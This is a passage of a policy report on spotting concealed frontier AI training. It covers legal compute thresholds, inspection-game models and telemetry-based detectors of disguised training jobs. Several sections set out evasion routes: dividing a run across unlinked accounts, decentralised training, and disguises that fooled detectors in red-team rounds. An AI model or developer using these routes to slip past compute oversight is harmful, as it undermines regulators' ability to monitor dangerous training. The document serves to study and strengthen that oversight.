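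Deterrence also makes an indicator's success harder to measure. Suppose that 70 of the 100 violators in the earlier example give up because disguise is too expensive, while the other 30 disguise their work so well that only 3 still show the sign. About 2,000 innocent customers still show it too, so only around 0.15% of flagged customers are violators. By that figure the indicator looks nearly useless, yet violations have fallen by 70%. Nobody can calculate that drop from the provider's records, because customers who gave up leave the same records as customers who never considered a violation.

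### Rules that allow for the response

A well-prepared provider would predict how evaders will react to a rule before choosing it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "Jury", which accepts or rejects people, and a "Contestant", who wants to be accepted. The Jury first publishes its rule. The Contestant sees the rule and may then change its own features at a cost. The Jury scores a point if its decision matches the Contestant's true class before any changes.

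The Contestant makes the same kind of comparison as the evader above. Hardt and colleagues give acceptance a value of +1 and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and the Contestant changes its features only if that costs less than 2. In their opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

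A hypothetical score shows how the Jury can allow for this. Suppose a provider rates jobs from 0 to 100 by how closely they resemble training, and wants to flag every job that would score 70 or more without manipulation. Lowering the score by one point costs a customer $10,000 in wasted computing, and avoiding a flag is worth $200,000. If the provider publishes a cut-off of 70, customers whose honest scores are in the seventies and most of the eighties will lower them enough to avoid a flag. If it instead announces that it will flag every score above 50, a customer with an honest score of 70 would have to spend the full $200,000 to avoid a flag, and so would gain nothing. A customer at 60 would spend $100,000 and avoid one. The published rule therefore flags exactly the jobs the provider wanted to flag, even though customers know the rule.

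That result holds only if every customer places the same value on avoiding a flag. A company with $10 million at stake would pay to lower its score by the full 100 points, so no cut-off would catch it, while a start-up might not be able to afford a reduction of even five. In export control, the violator is likely to have more at stake than the lawful customer, so the customers best able to pay for disguise may be the ones the rule is meant to catch. This is probably the main obstacle to applying the model to AI compute.

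Hardt and colleagues proved that the Jury can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have a structure they call separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c2(y) − c1(x)}

The cost of moving from x to y then depends on one value for x and another for y. Books fit this pattern, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Disguised computing may not, because the same change could cost little for one type of model and a prohibitive amount for another. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues showed that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places this problem in a wider family, in which publishing a prediction changes what it predicts.

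Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers lose money when they disguise a message, for instance by removing the link it was meant to spread. The new classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were only roughly right and spammers did only a little gaming. The spam was real, but the researchers had to model the cost of disguising it, and a compute provider would have to do the same with much less experience.

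Goodhart later helped formalize his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In the model, a statistician fits a formula to honest historical data and publishes it, and people then alter their features to get a more favorable prediction. In a simple case, changing a feature by an amount a costs ca²/2. If the feature has weight β in the formula, people change it by β/c, and their predictions come out too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, the error is 1. Doubling the weight quadruples the error, so a rule that relies heavily on one indicator gives people the most reason to manipulate it.

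A statistician who knows what it costs people to alter their features can correct everybody's prediction by subtracting the resulting error. People still pay to alter their features, because anyone who stopped would look worse than the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as wasteful and futile, and find that averaging several models reduces the waste. Their correction assumes that everyone faces the same known costs. They cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which costs differ between people and whoever sets the rule cannot remove the bias entirely.

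### Random checks

A provider can also make its checks unpredictable. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that began with arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing and environmental monitoring. It presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The extension is needed because the inspected party chooses its behaviour with the test in mind.

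Suppose again that a violation gains a company 10 and that the penalty is 40. An inspection costs the provider 1 and always finds a violation in time to prevent harm, while an undetected violation does 100 in damage. If the provider never inspects, the company violates. If the provider always inspects, the company complies, but then the provider can save money by stopping, and the company would violate again. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The company is indifferent between violating and complying when the chance of inspection is 10/50, or 20%, and the provider is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of a violation is 1/100, or 1%.

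Raising the penalty to 90 in this game means the provider needs to inspect only 10% of the time, but the company still violates 1% of the time because its violation rate depends on the provider's costs. The provider does better if it can commit in advance. If it credibly promises to inspect 21% of the time, the company expects to lose by violating, so it complies. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behaviour.

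The provider can publish the 21% without helping an evader, as long as nobody can predict or observe which customers it checks. Suppose the provider can make only one inspection in two months, and the company wants to violate once. If the company cannot tell whether it has been inspected, it faces a 50% risk of inspection in each month, and violating has an expected loss of 15. If it can tell, it can wait and violate in the second month if the provider used its inspection in the first. The provider's best plan is then to inspect in the first month with probability 1/6, which still leaves the company an expected gain of about 1.7.

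These figures also assume that inspections catch every violation. If they catch only half, the provider must inspect more than 40% of the time to deter the company. Random checks help little if they rely on documents that the customer can forge.

### Secret and public rules

Random checks keep the selection secret, but the rule is public. Hiding the rule itself is more contentious. Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common argument for secrecy, especially in credit scoring. They do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because information may leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. But they accept that a classifier may sometimes need secrecy to perform well.

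Whether the provider should publish the indicator may depend on how much disguise costs the company. If disguise costs 6 and leaves a 10% chance of detection, publishing the indicator persuades the company to comply. If the provider kept it secret, an unsuspecting company might commit the violation openly, and one such violation in ten would go undetected. If disguise costs only 3, publication doesn't persuade the company to comply, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 10%. The provider would then do better to keep the indicator secret for as long as it could.

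A company that suspects there are hidden indicators but doesn't know which ones may try to disguise every possible sign. If there are three signs and each costs 3 to disguise, the company would spend 9 of its gain of 10, and even a small risk of detection would make the violation unprofitable. Secrecy can raise the cost of disguise as well as delay it, although this advantage shrinks if one change hides several signs at once.

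Hiding a rule can also hurt the rule-setter. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) changes the model of Hardt and colleagues so that the Contestant has to estimate the rule. A Jury that keeps its rule hidden may not know what the Contestant believes about it. The paper finds that the Jury can be misled if it assumes the estimate is close enough that people will respond as if they knew the rule. Under certain conditions, the Jury classifies people less accurately than if it had published the rule, a loss the paper calls the "price of opacity".

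The invented training score shows how this could happen. The provider lowered its cut-off to 50 because it expected lawful customers with honest scores between 51 and 69 to lower their scores enough to avoid being flagged. If it hides the cut-off, those customers won't know they need to do this, and the provider will flag them all. It could instead hide a cut-off of 70, which would work perfectly if nobody learned of it. But a company that found out could lower its score to avoid being flagged, and the provider would not know which customers had done so.

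In this example, much of the harm falls on lawful customers, who face questions or lose access because of a rule they could not have known about. They may find it hard to contest a decision without knowing what triggered it. A small laboratory with an unusual workload probably cannot hire people to work out the rule, as a well-funded violator can.

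## Analyses of fixed compute thresholds and divided training runs

AI laws cannot keep their best-known indicator secret. They apply to models trained with more than a stated number of operations, and a developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will pass that number. For language models of the usual design, the estimate needs only two quantities:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

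Training a model with a trillion parameters passes 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, typically a word or part of one). The compute provider doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens, but it can estimate the total operations from the chips and hours it bills for. Few other indicators let two parties who distrust each other reach the same number from different data.

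The total also roughly tracks capability. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, point to scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. And a high threshold affects very few companies because reaching it is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million.

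### The thresholds in law at the end of 2026

| Law or bill | Threshold in operations | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
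| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill before the House of Representatives |

The consequences of passing a threshold vary. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the executive order required a report to the government, while the EU requires safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California requires developers to publish information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

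New York first passed a different test, which combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million, but the final text follows California's definition (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The governor signed it in March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The Illinois law uses the same two figures as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also cover only developers above 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but Lori Trahan, one of the two representatives who introduced it, is still rewriting it.

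The US also used this threshold for export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and said nobody had ever enforced it, The Vanguard USA reported.

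California's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to a model's total training compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer is therefore not exempt if it spreads the work over several accounts or months. But the developer is responsible for counting the compute, and an outsider who wants to check the count has to start from the records of individual accounts.

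### One training run in ten accounts

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s, given earlier, implies about half as many useful operations per chip. A provider that knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but has to guess how efficiently the customer used them, can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

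If the developer divides the run evenly among ten accounts, each account uses about 3,200 chips and performs 10^25 operations. A twofold error no longer matters, because every account is far below 10^26 either way. Each account still uses more than four times the 750 chips at which BIS's November rule applies, but that rule only helps if the provider knows a barred company is behind the account.

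Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the splitting of bank transactions. They argue that detecting it is probably feasible, given five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can record the important measurements of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can run a know-your-customer scheme.
4. Providers can report large jobs and the customers behind them to each other or to a central regulator.
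5. A developer wants to finish a new model within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

The time limit matters because the proposal is meant to slow secret training to three years or more, not to make it impossible. Typical training runs last about 100 days, according to the proposal, so a developer forced to take three years would be overtaken by the rest of the field and finish with an obsolete model.

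How long a developer can afford to take depends on how fast everyone else is moving. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a formula for the longest sensible run:

T = 1 / (gH + gS + gI)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as continuous rates. At current growth rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed annual growth to 6% for hardware efficiency, 50% for software efficiency and 3% for spending, T would rise to about two years. Strict regulation would therefore give an evader more time, which weakens the fifth assumption in the case where governments would most want to rely on it. Two years is still less than the three years that Seferis and Fist aim for.

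### The detection method

Seferis and Fist group evasion into three classes. In sequential evasion, a developer splits one training run into consecutive jobs, each continuing from the partly trained model. In distributed evasion, the developer trains on several accounts or providers at the same time and exchanges updates between them. In masked evasion, the developer disguises a training job as something else, such as inference or a scientific simulation. They consider sequential evasion the simplest and cheapest because it changes the logistics but almost none of the technical work.

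Their first algorithm classifies individual jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the algorithm classifies it as training. Otherwise, it checks total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between servers against fixed thresholds. A job counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds, potentially training if it reaches one or two, and not training if it reaches none.

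Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10^24 when the legal limit is 10^26, because a large run may consist of many smaller jobs. At the rate assumed above, about 320 chips would reach 10^24 operations in ninety days.

A second algorithm adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. For every possible stretch of time, it combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run side by side and exchange more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. If the combined total reaches the legal limit, or the combined speed reaches a second limit, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

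Seferis and Fist want the speed limit set low enough that training a leading model below it would take at least three to four years. For 10^26 operations in three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, or 2,600 chips at the assumed rate. Each of the ten accounts, with 3,200 chips, would exceed it alone, so the provider would not have to discover that they belonged together. However, dividing the run among more accounts would bring each one below the limit.

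Seferis and Fist argue that masking can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computing that the job needs. This is convincing for total operations, since the provider counts the chips and hours itself. They make the same claim about network traffic, which is less convincing because they also cite training methods that cut communication by a factor of about 500. This inconsistency does not undermine their algorithm, which treats a job as suspicious if it passes any one of the three thresholds. Experiments are needed to show whether a provider can then recognise a disguised training job.

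Seferis and Fist base their analysis on the five assumptions. They did not run their algorithms on real or simulated jobs, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They note that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent the training of leading models.

The network threshold could produce many false alarms because it would match the speed of modern connections between AI chips. Any well-built cluster might count as potentially training, including one used only to answer users' questions. Seferis and Fist accept this because they prefer unneeded inspections to a missed training run, and they expect few companies to be large enough to cause much trouble. That may be reasonable for customers with 30,000 chips, but it is less so for those with 320.

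### When the method fails

Seferis and Fist say their method would miss a divided run if developers learned to train the parts of a leading model almost independently, because with little or no data passing between the jobs, nothing would connect them. Detection would be even harder if the parts could also be small. They mention one such approach, in which developers train specialised components separately and combine them at the end, but say that nobody had shown it to work at the scale of leading models.

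These analyses also describe how a threshold can fail even when no one divides a training run. If a company publishes a powerful model's parameters, others can cheaply remove its safety training, which would produce a harmful version without any large training run for a provider to notice.

Their method has another weakness, which they do not discuss. The second algorithm starts from a customer's identity, so ten accounts under the names of apparently unrelated companies lead to ten separate calculations. To link the accounts, Seferis and Fist rely on names, addresses, card details and network addresses, the information that Heim and colleagues considered easiest to falsify. Data passing between the accounts might reveal the link, but only if the regulator ran the comparison across customers.

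### Decentralised training

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each copy train alone for many steps before sending a compressed update. Seferis and Fist assessed these methods based on experiments with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each, and judged it unclear whether the methods would scale.

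*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with participation open to anyone. The paper calls the run substantially larger than any earlier one on globally distributed hardware, and it appears to be the largest to date. Earlier runs include INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion. The paper reports that the finished model is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centres.

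Rahman puts the total training compute for Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of the American ones. This is also less than half the 10^24 at which Seferis and Fist would begin to treat a single job as suspicious because of its size. Even so, the run is much larger than the decentralised training experiments they considered.

*Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, reports the efficiency lost in a smaller run of this kind. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with machines joining and leaving throughout. They processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster with the same total computing power. By the formula above, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations.

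Rahman simulated much larger runs and concluded that a determined developer, using hardware below any proposed registration limit, could pass 10^24 operations for about $1.6 million, 10^25 for about $31 million, or 10^26 for about $3.8 billion. The last tenfold increase multiplies the cost by more than 120 because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. At 10^26, the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained conventionally with a fifth of the computing. Rahman calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present but thinks developers might pay it if regulation blocked them.

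These figures call for caution because Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values above 10^26 very uncertain. The simulation also concerns a developer that owns its hardware and has no cloud provider, so the billing records that Seferis and Fist rely on would not exist.

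### More providers and no shared reports

A developer who rents chips can weaken the first assumption without new training methods. Seferis and Fist count the providers that could host a whole leading run, but a divided run needs only providers that can each host part of it. Many more companies can supply 3,200 chips than 32,000.

There are also more places to rent compute than before. As BIS tightened its controls on chip sales to China, companies built data centres in neighbouring countries to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips.

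Seferis and Fist think exchanging reports would be technically easy, because providers already hold the information and could send customer numbers instead of names. They consider the politics difficult, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure and an international body. No such body exists. They suggest that providers might exchange information voluntarily, but a provider that did so would give its competitors information about its largest customers.

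BIS's November rule partly makes up for this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, besides limiting data centres that serve barred companies, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS can therefore ask questions in several of the countries where regional data centres have grown up. The answers would help it find barred companies, but nobody is required to add up what an American or European developer rents in different countries.

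### How a fixed number goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold can become less useful even if every customer is honest. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that algorithms for training AI become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later.

Over ninety days, that smaller run needs about 3,600 chips instead of 32,000. Two years of drift would reduce the visible size of the run about as much as dividing it among nine accounts, without the developer having to conceal anything.

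The rate itself is uncertain. Rahman also uses threefold improvement, but both papers draw on the same 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, so their agreement adds little. For a world that tightly restricts AI research, Rahman assumes 50% a year. The choice makes a large difference, as this calculation shows, with fivefold improvement added as a deliberately high case:

| Yearly improvement | Operations for the same result after two years | After four years |
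|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 5 times | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Seferis and Fist say that their method remains valid under drift and that only its thresholds need adjusting. But after two years at the threefold rate, the threshold for a suspicious job would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, which about 36 chips can perform in ninety days. The provider would then have to investigate far more lawful customers to find the same violation.

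Rahman cites estimates that spending on leading models rises 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, which together imply that the largest training runs grow almost fivefold a year. A government that wants to follow the few most advanced developers would therefore raise its threshold about 23-fold in two years, while one that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of capability would lower it ninefold. The two thresholds would then be about 200 times apart, so a legislature has to decide which aim it is pursuing before it can judge whether its threshold is out of date.

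Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The American threshold of 10^26, by contrast, may already be too high to catch leading models. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, which would put it below the threshold.

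California made its compute threshold hard to change. An earlier draft of the bill let the state's attorney general update the definition of a covered developer to keep up with technological advances, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed that power before the bill passed, according to a later analysis by the same committee (2025). A state department now reviews the definitions every year but may only recommend changes. New York and Illinois have copied the threshold, so correcting it would require action in three states.

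### Distillation and computation at inference

Distillation trains a smaller model on a large model's output to give it similar abilities. The smaller model may need very little computing, because the heavy computation was done to train the larger one. New York's original text covered models distilled from leading ones if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At two dollars per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a twenty-fifth of the general threshold. New York appears to have dropped this clause when it adopted California's definition of covered models.

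California's count includes later modifications to a model, but a distilled model is arguably a new model rather than a modification of its teacher. If so, the teacher's training would not count towards the distilled model's total. A training threshold also excludes computation at inference, although a model can often give better answers by doing more computation for each one. Rahman notes that developers can replace some training with additional inference and get the same performance. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore match one trained with more than 10^26 by using more computation per answer.

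BIS's chip limit avoids part of this problem because it applies to the capacity a barred company can use, whether for training or inference. But 750 chips can do more useful work each year as algorithms improve, so the same limit allows more over time.

### Thresholds as a first filter

The main argument for keeping FLOP thresholds is that they cost little to apply. A provider can use billing data it already has, which customers can hardly falsify, without affecting most customers. A developer that intends to comply, as large companies selling models to the public probably do, knows in advance what the law requires. Evaders have to pay for more accounts or for less efficient training. Even if they succeed, they create more contracts, payments and witnesses than a developer who trains in one place.

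Critics can reply that the threshold works best on the developers who need the least watching. It misses a run divided among unconnected accounts, and it may miss a distilled model even if the developer is honest. Adding other fixed thresholds doesn't necessarily help. New York's original test required both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. At the growth in computing per dollar that Rahman cites, a run that costs $139 million today would cost about $101 million next year and less than $100 million soon after. The law would then not cover the model, even if its training exceeded 10^26 operations.

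These objections are strong against using a threshold as the only test, but much weaker against using it to decide whom to question first. A customer above the line should have to explain what it is training and who owns it. When a customer is below the line, the provider knows only that one account did not do enough computing to cross it, and treating this as clearance helps evaders. Representative Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, which her co-author Jay Obernolte has not yet signed on to, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This approach is broader because it concerns what developers do with their models as well as how much computing they used to train them.

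## Experiments on recognising disguised training

A customer who passes a compute threshold may tell the provider that it is using the chips to answer users' questions or simulate the weather. The provider then has to check this claim without reading the customer's code. Reuel and colleagues listed workload classification that withstands deliberate gaming as an open problem, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found that nobody had systematically tested whether classification could withstand it. The same survey found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Two experiments, in June and September 2026, have since supplied some numbers.

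### Earlier classifiers

Proposals for monitoring cloud customers often cite a 95% accuracy figure that comes from the Supercloud, a research cluster at MIT. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled themselves. The jobs covered 26 types of neural network, and the records gave seven readings for each chip, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip was. The task was to identify the type of network from one minute of readings. The best of the first methods tried correctly identified the network in 93% of jobs using a minute from the middle of each job, but only 82% using the first minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data and look alike while they do it.

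Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, raised the accuracy to just over 95%. They split each job's full record into windows and gave the classifier the average or spread of the readings in each window, so it no longer depended on a single minute of data.

All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the classifier learned to tell one neural network from another, not to tell training from inference or a weather simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which is a different task and the one that a regulator cares about. The figure may also be somewhat generous for the task that Weiss and colleagues set. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 chip records. The researchers appear to have divided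 these records at random between building the classifier and testing it, so records of the same job could have been used for both.

Work on covert cryptocurrency mining came closer to the problem of misuse. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) used processors' built-in activity counters, which record events such as failures to find data in fast memory. To earn coins, a mining program must keep repeating one fixed calculation, which leaves a regular pattern in the counters. The researchers recorded 28 counters ten times a second on two laptops while running eleven kinds of mining and eleven demanding ordinary tasks, including video calls, a computer game and molecular simulations.

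The classifier distinguished mining from other activity with at least 99.9% accuracy on both laptops, and five seconds of data were enough. It also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs it had never seen, because they all had to do the same calculation. But a profile learned on one type of processor did not work on another.

Gangwal and colleagues assumed that the miner wants maximum profit and won't sacrifice any speed. They acknowledged that a miner could slow down or add other operations to change the pattern, and argued that this would make mining less attractive, but they did not test it. Their introduction gives a reason to doubt the assumption. By 2019, some covert miners were already giving up income to avoid notice by stopping whenever the owner was using the computer. A miner on somebody else's machine doesn't pay for the electricity, and may accept half the income for twice as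 long.

### A detector built for an opponent

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Over five rounds, they disguised training jobs as an evader would and tried to recognise them as a monitor would.

The monitor uses nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use, taken about once a second. None of them reveals the customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200 data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering. The disguises fell into 20 families.

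The detector calculates 166 features from each thirty-second window of readings, such as the average power, how much the power varies, whether it rises and falls at a regular interval, and how quickly memory fills up. A random forest then classifies the window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts the window by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. A single tree easily learns chance patterns in the data it was built on. Each tree in the forest is built from a different random sample of the data, so their individual mistakes partly cancel out in the vote.

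In the version meant for practical use, one forest classifies whether the job is AI work. If it is, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, and its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower. The signs of training evidently lie in combinations of readings, so a provider could not easily detect it with a few manual cut-offs.

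The detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly over the whole collection, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. For this test, Rahman and Tajdari put all windows from a given run in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the overlap in the Supercloud data. But the detector could still have trained on other runs with the same disguise. The 98.2% therefore applies to a monitor that already has samples of every disguise in use.

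A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for a 30-second window. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so if the rate applies to each one separately, a chip running an innocent job would set off nearly 90 false alarms a day. No provider would act on a single window, but it could count flags over a longer period. If a disguise were good enough that the detector flagged only 43% of its windows, the disguised job would still produce about 52 flags an hour, against about four for an average innocent job. The provider could easily tell the two apart if false alarms were spread evenly across innocent customers, but they may not be. A detector that misclassifies an unusual inference service as training once will probably do so all day.

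The detector carried over well to new hardware, unlike the mining profiles of 2019. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth, leaving out each model in turn. On undisguised jobs, it was at least 99% accurate for every chip model left out. It did less well when trained on a single chip model, particularly when that was a consumer chip and the test was on a data-centre one, but a provider or regulator should easily be able to get readings from several chip models.

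### Erosion and recovery over five rounds

Rahman and Tajdari began with a detector trained only on ordinary jobs. It was right 97.6% of the time on average when tested on kinds of ordinary job that were not in its training data. The evader then introduced disguises, the monitor retrained the detector on them, and the evader tried new ones. The table shows the share of disguised training that each detector recognised in the first four rounds. Each range runs from the most successful disguise to the least successful.

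| Round and general kind of disguise | Detector that had seen no disguises | Detector from the previous round | Retrained, disguise seen | Retrained, disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | – | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3. Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
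| 4. Combinations, on one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Disguises spread over several chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |

The second column shows how quickly an indicator can erode. In round 2, a detector that made almost no mistakes on honest customers missed one of the disguises every time. Judging it by its accuracy on ordinary jobs, as people have judged the Supercloud classifiers, would have been badly misleading.

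In the experiment, the monitor recovered completely once it had labelled samples of each disguise, which the evader handed over at the end of the round. A provider would have to obtain samples by catching a disguised customer some other way, for instance through a whistleblower, or by inventing the disguise itself before an evader did.

Rahman and Tajdari used a held-out test to estimate how well the detector would recognise disguises it had not seen. They removed one family of disguise from the examples, retrained the detector on the rest, and tested it on the missing family, repeating this for each family in turn. The detector recognised 95.2% on average over the 18 families in the first four rounds. In the fifth round, where the evader knew how the detector worked, detection rates for unseen disguises were 43–87% after retraining. Including that round lowers the average to 92.2%.

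These averages are easily confused with the 98.2%, partly because Rahman and Tajdari's policy discussion refers to 98.2% accuracy with "leave-one-out adversarial robustness". *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the second of the two experiments, uses the 92.2% when comparing the results. That figure is fairer for a monitor facing an unfamiliar disguise, but it is still an average. An evader doesn't choose a disguise at random, and the one that worked best in round 1 escaped detection about four times in ten even in the held-out test.

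The held-out test may also overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. When Rahman and Tajdari removed one disguise from round 3, the detector was still trained on the other disguise in that round, which rested on a related idea. The third column of the table shows a harder test, in which the detector was trained only on disguises from earlier rounds and then faced one based on a new idea. In round 3 it recognised 48–57%, slightly less than the detector that had never seen any disguise, so training on the two earlier rounds did not help. In round 4 the earlier training helped a good deal with disguises on one chip and hardly at all with those on several.

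The detector gets better at resisting variations on a known trick, and there is some evidence that it also gets better in general. After only five rounds, it is uncertain whether the improvement would continue. Rahman and Tajdari want more rounds with informed evaders to find out whether the detector keeps improving or anyone who obtains it can always defeat it.

Rahman and Tajdari are most confident about recognising training on several chips at once, which is the case that matters most to regulators, since nobody trains a leading model on one chip. The evader has to disguise the traffic between the chips as well as the activity on each one. They detected almost all such attempts in the held-out test. But they used at most eight chips, all inside one machine, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. A run of 10^26 operations links tens of thousands of chips through a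 different kind of network. They expect such a run to be at least as recognisable, which is plausible but untested.

The result is also limited because Rahman and Tajdari wrote the disguises, built the detector, and decided when each round was over. They used a standard AI programming library and did not write the low-level chip code that a well-funded developer could. An outside team with several million dollars at stake might find a disguise that Rahman and Tajdari missed, and the two have invited others to try. Their sample of ordinary jobs also left out services that answer many users at once and the routine processing of business data. Both are common in real data centres, so the false-alarm rate there could be higher or lower.

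### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp fitted a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. The probe is a coil that goes around the cable and senses changes in the current. It took ten million readings a second, compared with about one a second from the chip's own reports. Each recording lasted five seconds.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 were of inference, using 17 openly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. The other 250 were of 25 simple programs unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers. The detector again consisted of two random forests, and they tested it on language models it had not learned from. It correctly classified 97% of recordings as training, inference or unrelated to AI. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

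The clearest sign of training came from the parameter update that ends each training step and doesn't occur during inference. During the update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does relatively little arithmetic, so its current briefly drops and fluctuates more slowly.

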